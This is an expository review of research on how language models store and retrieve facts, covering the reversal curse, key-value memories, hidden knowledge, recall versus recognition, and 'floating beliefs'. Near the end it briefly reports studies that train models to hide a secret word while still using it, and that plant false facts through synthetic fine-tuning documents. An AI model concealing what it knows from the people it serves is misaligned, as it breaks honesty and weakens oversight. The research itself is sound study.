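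Models have to learn in training how to use a fact in the prompt. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on seven facts about each of many groups of invented people. They tested prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", with names new to the models. One-layer models completed about 10% of these correctly, while models with two or three layers reached about 85%. This fits a two-step mechanism, although the researchers didn't look for induction heads.

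The amount of training data mattered too. After training on 2,000 groups, a 12-layer model could infer over 95% of the unstated relations between people in its training data but almost none between new people in a prompt, the reverse of the usual advantage for prompted facts. After training on 10,000 groups, it correctly completed at least 95% of the prompts.

A model can use a prompted fact in either direction, even though the causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones. In "The architect of the Skerrin Point lighthouse was Edda Vollmer", the vector at "Vollmer" can take in information about the lighthouse, but the vector at "lighthouse" can't take in anything about Vollmer. The question comes after the whole sentence, though, so its tokens can attend to all of it.

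A small example shows why one position is enough to answer questions in both directions. Let (1, 0) stand for the lighthouse and (0, 1) for Vollmer. By a middle layer, the vector at "Vollmer" could hold Vollmer in its first half and the lighthouse in its second, as (0, 1, 1, 0). A question about the lighthouse's architect produces the query (0, 0, 1, 0). Its dot product with the vector is 1, and the layer copies the first half, which is Vollmer. A question about what Vollmer designed produces the query (0, 1, 0, 0). Its dot product with the vector is also 1, and the layer copies the second half, which is the lighthouse.

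That construction shows one way to do the job, but a trained model may use another. Large models can do it, since GPT-3 reversed prompted facts almost perfectly. In experiments by Zhu, Liu and colleagues, small models did far worse on reversed questions than on forward ones even with the fact in the prompt, so using a prompted fact in both directions seems to be another learned skill.

### Recalling a fact from the weights

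A feed-forward network has the same basic form as attention, except that its keys and values are weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V,

where x is a token's vector. The network compares x with each row of K, and the function f typically replaces negative scores with zero. Each remaining score is a coefficient that determines how much of the matching row of V goes into the output. Geva, Schuster and colleagues conjecture that each key responds to some pattern in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. Attention computes new keys and values from every prompt, but these stay the same until someone trains the model again. The coefficients also don't have to sum to 1, so several memories can contribute at full strength. According to *Transformer Key-Value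 Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many keys as a token's vector has entries. A model with vectors of length 4,096 would therefore have 16,384 memories in each layer.

Recalling a fact uses both attention and feed-forward layers. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the stages of recall identified in earlier papers such as *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a model learned in training that Edda Vollmer grew up in Trieste, and the prompt is "Edda Vollmer grew up in".

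1. An early attention layer brings "Edda" into the vector at "Vollmer", so that this one vector represents the whole name.
2. Feed-forward layers match the name to their keys and add what the weights associate with it, which might include her profession as well as Trieste. The causal mask hides "grew up in" from this position, so the layers can't yet select the relevant fact.
3. The vector at the last word, "in", takes in the relation, which is that the prompt is about where someone grew up.
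4. A later attention layer uses the relation in its query and extracts the place from the vector at "Vollmer".

Some of the evidence about where models store facts comes from causal interventions, in which researchers corrupt or replace part of the computation and see whether the answer changes. This is stronger evidence than finding a fact in a layer's output, because the model might not use the fact from there. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports interventions on the attention and feed-forward parts of several families of models. Early feed-forward layers played a key role in storing facts in GPT-type models, but facts were more concentrated in attention in models based on Qwen. This suggests that not all models store facts mainly in their feed-forward layers.

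Zucchet and colleagues intervened during training instead. They trained models with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people and found a long plateau in performance, during which the models had learned which birthplaces were common but not who was born where. They then trained a new model from scratch, making it use attention patterns from an earlier run. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the earlier run's plateau. When they came from very early in that run, it learned more slowly than with patterns from an untrained model.

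The proposed explanation is that attention has to find the name before the feed-forward layers can learn much about the person. Until then, the correction for a wrong birthplace is spread over irrelevant words and hardly reaches the name. The test of this explanation is causal, but it covers only a small model and a very regular kind of text.

Recall can also depend on cues other than the name. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer model on 256 invented subjects with eight attributes each. The words between subject and attribute always indicated which attribute was coming. The model learned the facts, but it scored near zero on prompts that replaced those words with a list of pairs, like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," (where the answer would be Greece). After fine-tuning on such lists for half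 of the subjects, the model could also recall facts about the other half from lists. Those facts were already in the weights, but before fine-tuning the model could not look them up from a list.

### Why a stored association runs one way

The simplest model of a trained fact is a single matrix. Take a = (1, 0) for the lighthouse and b = (0, 1) for Vollmer again, as column vectors, and store the association from one to the other as W = baᵀ. Written out, W has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Multiplying by each vector gives

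Wa = b(a · a) = b × 1 = b

Wb = b(a · b) = b × 0 = 0.

The lighthouse is the key and Vollmer is the value, so looking up the lighthouse retrieves Vollmer, but looking up Vollmer retrieves nothing. *DiffER* (2026) gives the same explanation for real feed-forward layers, where reaching a value does not activate its key.

Wb is zero because a and b are at right angles, but the matrix would work in only one direction even if they weren't. For any input x, Wx is b multiplied by the number a · x, so the output is always a multiple of b. If the vectors overlapped, with b = (0.6, 0.8), then Wb would be 0.6b, and a question about Vollmer would return a weaker copy of Vollmer's own vector.

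The matrix contains the information needed for the reverse direction, because Wᵀb = a, but a forward pass only multiplies by W. To answer both questions, the model would need to store a second association, abᵀ. The matrix would then be W′ = baᵀ + abᵀ, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

A matrix can store many facts as a sum of such products, and each can be recovered with little interference from the others as long as the input vectors are nearly at right angles. The toy model leaves out most of a transformer. It doesn't represent the relation between two names, so it can't distinguish the architect of a lighthouse from its keeper. Names are single vectors instead of strings of tokens, and there is only one layer, with no attention and no function f. It also uses the same vector for Vollmer as an input and as an output, which a real model may not do.

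### What a training step changes

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses how such a matrix develops in training. In the simplest case, the model is a table with a row for each possible input token and a column for each possible next token. Its entries are scores that softmax turns into probabilities.

Suppose there are four tokens, A to D, and every score starts at 0, so every probability is 25%. A gradient step of size 1 on the text "A B" adds 0.75 to the score for B in row A and subtracts 0.25 from the other three scores in that row. The probability of B after A rises to about 48%. Row B doesn't change, so the probability of A after B is still 25%.

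*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) describes what many such steps add up to. Any linear layer trained by gradient descent computes

output for x = (initial weights) x + Σ (correction from example i) × (input of example i · x).

The change that training makes to the layer's output is a sum over the training examples, equivalent to attention without the softmax. The keys are the inputs the layer received in training, and the values are the corrections training made to its output. If training never corrected the output towards the lighthouse when the input was Vollmer, no term in the sum links Vollmer to the lighthouse.

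In a full-sized model, a training step on "A is B" changes weights in every layer, including some that the model will use when B is the input. The step could therefore make A more likely after B, but only as a side effect, because the loss measures only how likely B is after A. Side effects can also do harm. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on new people quickly corrupted what its feed-forward layers had stored about people it had already learned about.

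### Explanations of the reversal failure

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributed the failure partly to the training objective, and *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) compared it to linear regression. If two standardized quantities have a correlation of 0.5, the best prediction of the second is 0.5 times the first. Solving that equation for the first gives 2 times the second, but the best prediction is again 0.5 times, so a rule fitted in one direction is wrong for the other. The comparison is only an intuition, and the second paper concedes that it doesn't extend to deep networks.

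Zhu, Huang and colleagues turned the objective-based explanation into a proof. Their training data includes many pairs in both orders, so the model has every chance to pick up the rule, and one pair in a single order. For a simplified one-layer model, they prove that at every moment of training

reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε,

where ε can be very small if the vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, cutting the training loss to a hundredth of its starting value guarantees almost nothing in the other direction, because the reverse loss must stay above 95% of where it began.

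The proof assumes nearly perpendicular vectors and one token per entity. Zhu, Huang and colleagues checked the result on a 24-layer model trained from scratch on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. The model learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but when tested on the 60 pairs in the order it hadn't seen, it did no better than chance, and its scores stayed close to zero.

A loss function that treated both directions alike would avoid the asymmetry, but it would also teach the model "tall is John" from "John is tall". Ordinary text doesn't always state facts in both orders either, which Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute to Zipf's law in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. Under this law, a few items appear very often and most appear rarely, so many facts may appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

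#### Is the limit fixed?

A model can learn to recall facts in reverse without reversed sentences in its training data. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data. They prove that a one-layer transformer trained on these sentences and the forward facts can answer reversed questions.

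The proof relies on the fact that gradient descent, in the proof's set-up, tends to find weights with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A two-by-two matrix illustrates the idea, leaving out the proof's other conditions. The forward fact and the two identities make a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), where the 0 is the missing link from B back to A. Its nuclear norm is about 2.24. Changing the 0 to a 1 lowers the norm to 2, so the solution with the smaller norm includes the reverse fact.

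Ma and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 100 randomly matched couples. The model got no reversals right when trained on the forward facts alone, and the added sentences raised its accuracy to about 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but 10% when they were three tokens long.

Plain identity sentences did not help this model. The researchers had to use "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which trains the model to produce Alice's name from a description of Bob. This is fairly close to a reversed fact, even though Bob's name never appears. The result is consistent with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that a model can reverse a fact only if it has been trained to predict the entity that comes first in the forward statement.

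#### Word order or the meaning of the relation

Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested whether models fail at reversals because of word order or because they haven't learned that "son" is the inverse of "father". After training on "A is the father of B", their models did well on "Who is the son of A?", even though the text never stated that relation, because the question still leads from A to B. They did much worse on "Who is the father of B?", which repeats the stated relation but leads from B to A.

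The drop was about as large for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no inverse word to learn. For people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders, performance was nearly equal in both directions. For these small models, there is good evidence that the drop didn't happen because they hadn't learned what the relations mean. The researchers also continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the same data, but they didn't test it on reversals.

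#### One entity, two representations

Wang and Sun (2025) propose a different cause in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* A model's lower layers represent a name it has read, and its upper layers represent a name it is about to produce. Wang and Sun conjecture that the two representations of the same name don't match, so the model in effect has one Vollmer as a subject and another as an object, and can't connect what it has learned about them.

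In one test, each entity had its own learned vector in place of a name. Standard transformers then learned to reverse facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. (This is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a score of 1 means the right answer always ranked first.) When the same entities had two-token names, accuracy was 0.0%, whatever the model's depth. Training the model to predict the internal representation of the next entity instead of its name restored much of the ability.

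Their second conjecture concerns interference between entities. If two names activate many of the same keys, an update for one also moves the other. The change in the representation of a is

Δa = −η‖α‖² (gradient for a) − η(α · β) (gradient for b),

where η is the size of the step and α and β are the activations for the two names. If ‖α‖² is 1 and α · β is 0.4, then a moves by 40% of the step that was meant for b. As this predicts, results got worse when more entities shared a first or last name, and in deeper models they could fall almost to zero when 20 entities shared each one. Special memory layers that keep names apart helped considerably, but only in models that Wang and Sun had already trained to predict representations. With the ordinary objective, those layers made no difference.

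A strength of these experiments is that they change the proposed causes directly, but all the models were small, and the researchers had to know in advance where the representations would form. The success with entity vectors is also hard to reconcile with the 24-layer model's failure on single-token entities. Wang and Sun used at least 2,500 entities to teach the rule and trained for 3 million steps, whereas the earlier study used 140 pairs, so a shortage of examples may explain part of that failure.

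*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) proposes, in Wang and Sun's summary, that the reversal curse may be related to biases in how language models retrieve facts.

#### What changes when reversal works

Coda-Forno and colleagues studied models in which training had fixed the problem. They trained BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and Gemma-3 4B, an ordinary next-token model from Google, to fill in hidden words, using a different method for each. They then repeated the training without ever hiding the first entity, so the models never had to predict it.

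| Dataset | BERT-style training | Gemma-3 with hidden words | First entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple synthetic facts (models trained from scratch) | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column gives causal evidence about training because only the prediction targets changed. The evidence about what the models store is weaker. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal vectors for a fact and its reversal and found them far apart. They also trained a linear classifier to recognize the step from a fact to its reversal. For one kind of training, the classifier couldn't distinguish this step from a step to an unrelated fact. For the other, it mostly confused the step with one to another fact about the same entity. This suggests the models stored the two directions separately. But the researchers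 didn't alter the vectors to see whether the answers changed, and a linear classifier would miss a nonlinear link.

Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens at any position, may transfer more of what they learn about a fact in one direction to the other. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, a small training step on the forward fact also lowers the loss on the reversed one. In the four-token example above, by contrast, a step on "A B" did not change the probability of A after B. The result covers only a single small step, and how the effect combines across layers is still unknown.

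### In-context learning as gradient descent

Some researchers have argued that a transformer carries out gradient descent as it reads examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. The idea rests on algebra. For example, a prompt might give two values of a linear function, f(1, 0) = 2 and f(0, 1) = 3, and ask for f(1, 1).

A gradient step of size 1 on the squared error (with the usual factor of one half), starting from zero weights, gives the weights 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3). The prediction for (1, 1) is then 5. Attention without softmax can use the example inputs as keys and the outputs as values. Its query, (1, 1), has a dot product of 1 with each key, and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1, which is also 5. In general, both methods compute

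Σ (output of example i) × (input of example i · x).

This is the same formula as in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, with the prompt's examples in place of the training examples. Zhu, Huang and colleagues cite proofs that transformers can implement gradient descent in this way, and Vasudeva and colleagues cite several studies of transformers trained from scratch on linear regression. These results concern what a transformer could compute, or what small transformers do on problems designed for the experiments, and they don't establish that a large language model does the same with a fact in its prompt.

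In the reversal tests, GPT-3 reversed prompted facts almost every time. This is a problem for the simplest version of the claim, that reading "A is B" has the same effect as a gradient step on "A is B". If it did, the model would get better at going from A to B but no better at going from B to A, and prompted facts would fail at reversals just as trained ones do.

Reading a prompt could still be a kind of gradient descent, but on different examples from the ones that fine-tuning would use. The equivalence leaves open which vectors serve as inputs and which as outputs. Earlier layers can prepare the sentence so that attention uses Vollmer as a key and the lighthouse as a value, as well as the other way round. That would amount to a gradient step on both directions of the fact, using a reversed example that the model made while reading. Training on next-token prediction has no such stage, because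 the text fixes which token is the input and which is the target.

*Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* tested both methods in medium-sized models. It reports that learning from the prompt depends more heavily on expectations from pretraining than fine-tuning does, and it treats the two as distinct learning algorithms.

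## Facts that are stored but hard to reach

A model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it, as Vasudeva and colleagues' small model did when the prompt was a bare list of pairs. Asking whether a model has learned a fact is therefore too crude. Suppose a model has trained on the sentence "The architect of the Skerrin Point lighthouse was Edda Vollmer". The four tests below, which usually get harder from top to bottom, show how much the model can do with that sentence.

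| What the model has to do | Test | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the trained sentence | "The architect of the Skerrin Point lighthouse was" | "Edda Vollmer" |
| Recognize the fact | "Who designed the Skerrin Point lighthouse, Edda Vollmer or Hugo Lind?" | "Edda Vollmer" |
| Recall it from a new wording | "Whose work is the lighthouse at Skerrin Point?" | "Edda Vollmer's" |
| Apply it without being asked for it | "Proofread this leaflet: 'Visit the lighthouse that Hugo Lind designed at Skerrin Point.'" | The model points out that the architect was Vollmer |

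A model that guesses will pass the recognition test half the time, so researchers need to run the test on many facts. The proofreading test needs a control, in which the prompt also contains the sentence about Vollmer. If the model still misses the mistake, it is bad at proofreading, and the test doesn't measure whether it can access the trained fact.

### Biographies in one wording or several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, found a very large gap between models' ability to complete a sentence and their ability to answer a question about it. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography used six sentences to give the person's date and city of birth, university, degree subject, employer and city of work. Anya Briar Forger, for instance, was born on October 2, 1996, and worked for Meta Platforms.

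They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it the same questions about the other half. The model had trained on the second group's biographies, but not on any questions about those people.

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
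| Five with different wording, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, each shuffled differently | 70% |
| Five with different wording, each shuffled differently | 96.6% |

The model in the top row had memorized the biographies. When it continued one, it got the first token of each detail right over 99% of the time. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name, raised its score to 9.7%. It scored 33% on them and only about 5% on average on everything else. A model more than five times as large did no better after 1,350 passes through the data.

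To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. They ran the biographies through each model and tested at several points whether a probe could already identify the employer. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it was right almost every time. In the model trained on five shuffled rewordings, it was right almost every time as soon as the person's name had appeared.

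The first model seems to have learned something like "the person who was born on October 2, 1996, and studied communications at MIT works for Meta Platforms". That is enough to complete the biography, but a question about Anya's employer contains only her name, which the model hadn't connected to the employer. The probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. However, models trained on datasets that made the details readable earlier in the biography also tended to answer better, which supports the explanation.

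When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Varied biographies of some people also improved the answers about people who had only one. Both results suggest that a model can learn how to look up a kind of fact and apply that skill to people it has never answered questions about.

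### The wording of the request

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the skill of retrieving facts from the facts themselves. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy was trained only on statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other was trained on the same facts in five forms, including questions and lines such as "Capital of A: B." They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new countries, using only statements.

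| Prompt about a new country | Practice on statements only | Practice on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The two copies had learned the new capitals equally well, so the difference must come from the earlier practice. The practice helped even when its facts were wrong. When it paired every country with the wrong capital, the average score on the two colon prompts in the middle of the table was still 68.1%, compared with 1.2% after practice on statements alone. Practice on currencies gave 94.4%. Training on the new statements for four times as long left the score on the list prompt, "- Capital of X:", at zero.

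The skill is fairly narrow, though. The list prompt differs from one of the practised forms only by a hyphen, and the practice helped much less with the last two prompts in the table, which share no pair of adjacent tokens with any practised form.

Jang and colleagues also gave list prompts to the copy trained only on statements, but replaced its internal vector just before the answer with the one from a statement prompt. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap cut accuracy on statement prompts from 99.7% to 2.3%. A vector from a prompt about a different country worked nearly as well (95.1%), so the vector can't simply have carried the answer. The capital must have been in the weights, but the list prompt had failed to trigger its recall.

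These results come from models with at most 1.5 billion weights and very regular training text. The effect may be weaker in larger models, which were trained on many more ways of requesting facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest model tested, already scored 60.3% on the list prompt without a swap.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compared questions that stayed close to a source's wording with more natural rewordings. They found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests on 13 models, some of them very large. This doesn't contradict the small-model result, because both versions were ordinary questions, which chatbots are trained extensively to answer.

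### Recognizing a fact without being able to recall it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, with ten paraphrases of each. After every pass through the data, they tested recall by asking the models to name the cure, and recognition by asking whether a proposed cure was right. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they could produce them.

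Further training closed the gap in most cases, although one of the smallest models never caught up. The training loss could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed, so a developer who watched only the loss wouldn't know which stage a fact had reached.

When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more gradually and levelled off at a higher score.

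They found a similar gap in OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When asked for the final score of a basketball game from around 2013, the model was right 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores that a user proposed and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model's judgements of the two scores are independent, it accepts only Alice's score 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of the time and only Bob's 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% of the time. It accepts both about 10% of the time and neither about 18% of the time.

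Recognizing a fact is easier than recalling it, partly because a yes-or-no answer takes one decision, while a name or a score may take several tokens, each chosen from the whole vocabulary. The yes-or-no question also includes the proposed answer, which serves as a cue. A model with only a faint association between "Vollmer" and "Skerrin Point" might accept Vollmer as the architect without being able to name her.

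Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, but only 74% when the question reversed it. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. They infer that models learn the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one.

The inference is doubtful, because the options give the model another way to answer. When asked which of four buildings Vollmer designed, it can recall the architect of each one, which uses the fact in its original direction. Berglund and colleagues' probability test didn't allow this method because the prompt listed no candidate names, and GPT-3 showed no trace of the reversed facts.

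### How much large models store but fail to recall

A model could also have information that doesn't show in its answers at all. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such hidden knowledge in three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each of about 1,700 questions, on subjects such as spouses and record labels, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and scored them in several ways. They defined knowledge of a fact as

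K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

If a set contains two correct answers ("Vollmer" and "Edda Vollmer") and three incorrect ones, there are six pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. A scoring method that ranks the correct answer higher in four of them has K = 0.67.

Some of the methods used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would call an answer true. For another, the researchers trained a probe on other questions and applied it to the model's internal vectors. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher in relative terms than the best output-based method's. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma but only 14% for Meta's Llama.

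For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The model may still have given it some probability, since an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 attempts. The probe is also something researchers add, so its success shows that the information is in the model but not that the model can use it.

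Calderon and colleagues could test the largest commercial models because their method didn't require access to a model's internals. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer and had it continue, or replaced the last sentence with a question. To check recall, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 26–34%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model had more recall failures than the smallest because it had stored far more facts.

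The scoring rule exaggerates this gap. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independent of the others, it would appear to store 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) and recall only 66% (0.9⁴), even though no test was harder than another. Questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the rule probably explains only part of the result. The article text might also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that were hard to guess.

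#### Writing before answering

Better evidence comes from letting the models write out their reasoning, which Calderon and colleagues call "thinking". Thinking let the models get right 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of those they hadn't stored. It also cut GPT-5's gap between original and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. The facts needed no chain of deductions, so the writing seems to have helped the models find them.

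*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines how reasoning helps models recall facts. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. On a hard set of factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% when the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

The rest of the improvement came largely from recalling related facts. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned and listed the earlier kings first. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the remaining facts in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in the share of questions that the model could get right within a given number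 of attempts. While reasoning, the model had been writing facts it learned in training into its own context, where they served as cues for the fact it needed.

False facts in a model's reasoning can also mislead it. On a set of simple questions about people and things, 71.1% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Harder questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

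Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, found that more reasoning effort barely changed recall in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. They compared levels of effort in models already told to reason, whereas the other two studies compared reasoning with none. Reasoning may also help less with their questions about game scores and lottery numbers, since few related facts would help a model recall an exact score. Recall also depends on how a model reasons. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, report that reasoning models don't reason as well as they can by default when they need to recall a fact.

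The findings on hidden knowledge and the benefits of reasoning still need more independent checks, because Zorik Gekhman and Eran Ofek worked on *Inside-Out*, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and *Thinking to Recall*, all with colleagues at Google Research.

### Facts that a model can state but not apply

A model that reliably recalls a fact may not be able to apply it. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) took models that could give the birth date and degree subject of almost everyone in a set of 100,000 people, and fine-tuned them on questions that depended on those details. Some questions asked whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. Others asked which of two people had the "luckier" degree, according to an invented ranking of 100 subjects. The models were trained on the answers for half the people and tested on the other half.

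| Question | Guessing | Answer given at once | Fact written out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was this person born in a later month than that one? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Is this person's degree luckier than that one's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

Even on the month question, which only requires sorting twelve months into odd and even, the model was right just 76% of the time after 10,000 examples. On the degree question, a larger model barely beat guessing after 2.5 million examples. The models could learn the ranking, since they used it almost perfectly after writing down the two subjects. Neither practice with written-out facts nor extra practice at stating the facts carried over when the model had to answer immediately.

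GPT-4 had similar trouble in 2023. It could give the birth dates of the tested celebrities 99% of the time. But for celebrities born between 1900 and 1910, when it had to say immediately which of two was born earlier, it was right only 52.3% of the time. It could tell at once whether the sum of two small numbers in its prompt was even, so it could do a step without writing it down. It had difficulty when it also had to recall the numbers from its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li treat the GPT-4 results only as illustrations because they couldn't check its training data. Current models may do much better.

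### Floating beliefs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, used the phrase "floating beliefs" in 2007 for beliefs that aren't connected to any anticipated experience. A person may insist such a belief is true without expecting anything in particular to happen because of it. The phrase isn't an established technical term in research on language models.

In the lighthouse tests, a model with a floating belief can complete and recall a fact but doesn't apply it. It names Vollmer when asked for the architect, then approves the leaflet that credits Hugo Lind. It would catch the mistake if the sentence about Vollmer were in its prompt. The degree subjects in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment nearly fit this description. A model that can give a capital only after "The capital of X is" has a more basic problem, because it can't reliably recall the fact.

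A fact may be floating in one setting and not in another. The model could use the same degree subjects once it wrote them down, so anyone who calls a fact floating has to specify whether the model could write out its reasoning.

Other conditions can look the same from outside, and a single question won't distinguish them.

| Condition | How to recognize it |
|---|---|
| Never learned | The model can't complete the trained sentence, and it chooses the right option no more often than chance |
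| Floating | The model gives the fact on request, but its other answers are the same as if it had never learned it |
| Withheld | The model refuses or avoids a direct question, but the fact affects other answers or comes out under different instructions |
| Overwritten | The model gives a newer answer in place of the original one |

A withheld fact can be almost the opposite of a floating one. Researchers have trained models to hide a word, such as "smile", while giving hints about it in a guessing game. The models won't state the word, but they have to use it to choose good hints. However, a model that refuses to answer may not have the fact. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small version of GPT-5.4, refused most questions about less-documented events, and Davidson and colleagues note that its accuracy on those questions was close to zero.

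Overwriting can also be incomplete. Davidson and colleagues taught models a fact, then continued training on the same sentences with a new answer. None of the new sentences stated that the old answer was wrong. The models stopped producing the old answer, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they answered yes to both. If later training documents named Hugo Lind as the lighthouse's architect, a model tested only on the architect's name might seem to have lost Vollmer, but it would still answer yes when asked whether she was the architect.

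### Facts that come up too often

Salience is how readily a fact affects an answer when the question doesn't ask for it. A floating belief has too little salience. One way to measure salience would be to take a model trained on who designed a lighthouse and give it leaflets that name the wrong architect, along with unrelated requests, such as one for a joke about a barista. Ideally, the trained fact would affect how the model handles the leaflets but not the jokes. A floating belief would affect neither, while a fact that is too salient would lead the model to mention lighthouses in the jokes.

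Training on a narrow set of documents can push a model in that direction. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The researchers ran 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in its internal vectors over the first five tokens. They translated this average into the words it made more likely. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top word was "Culinary".

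The researchers also magnified the change and added it back into the model as it generated text. When they asked the baking model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to produce something resembling a cake recipe.

Because the researchers magnified the change, the recipe doesn't show how often the model would bring up cakes in ordinary conversation. But the change did affect the fine-tuned models' normal output to some extent, because removing it made them better at predicting unrelated text and worse at predicting their own training documents. The researchers think the change is a form of overfitting, in which the model learns what all the training documents have in common and applies it everywhere. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect, though in some cases the model then learned the intended material less well.

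In Lampinen and colleagues' celebrity test, a related problem affected the model's actual choices, which were biased towards practised names. Those names had too much influence, and the facts about the people in the questions had too little. Fine-tuning can therefore cause both problems in the same model.

### Whether "belief" is the right word

Someone could object that a floating belief isn't a belief at all. On a common view in philosophy, believing something involves being disposed to reason and act as though it were true. A model that names Vollmer and then approves the leaflet isn't disposed to do that. It can produce a sentence on request, much as an actor can recite lines. It also hasn't internalized the statement in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' sense.

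But people fail to apply their beliefs too. Someone who knows that Monday is a public holiday may still walk to the bank that morning, and nobody would conclude that they never believed it. A reminder usually corrects the mistake. Writing the fact down works like a reminder for a model, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment it raised accuracy from near chance to almost 100%. Calderon and colleagues similarly compare failures of recall to having a name on the tip of one's tongue, although they don't claim that models have human-like mental processes.

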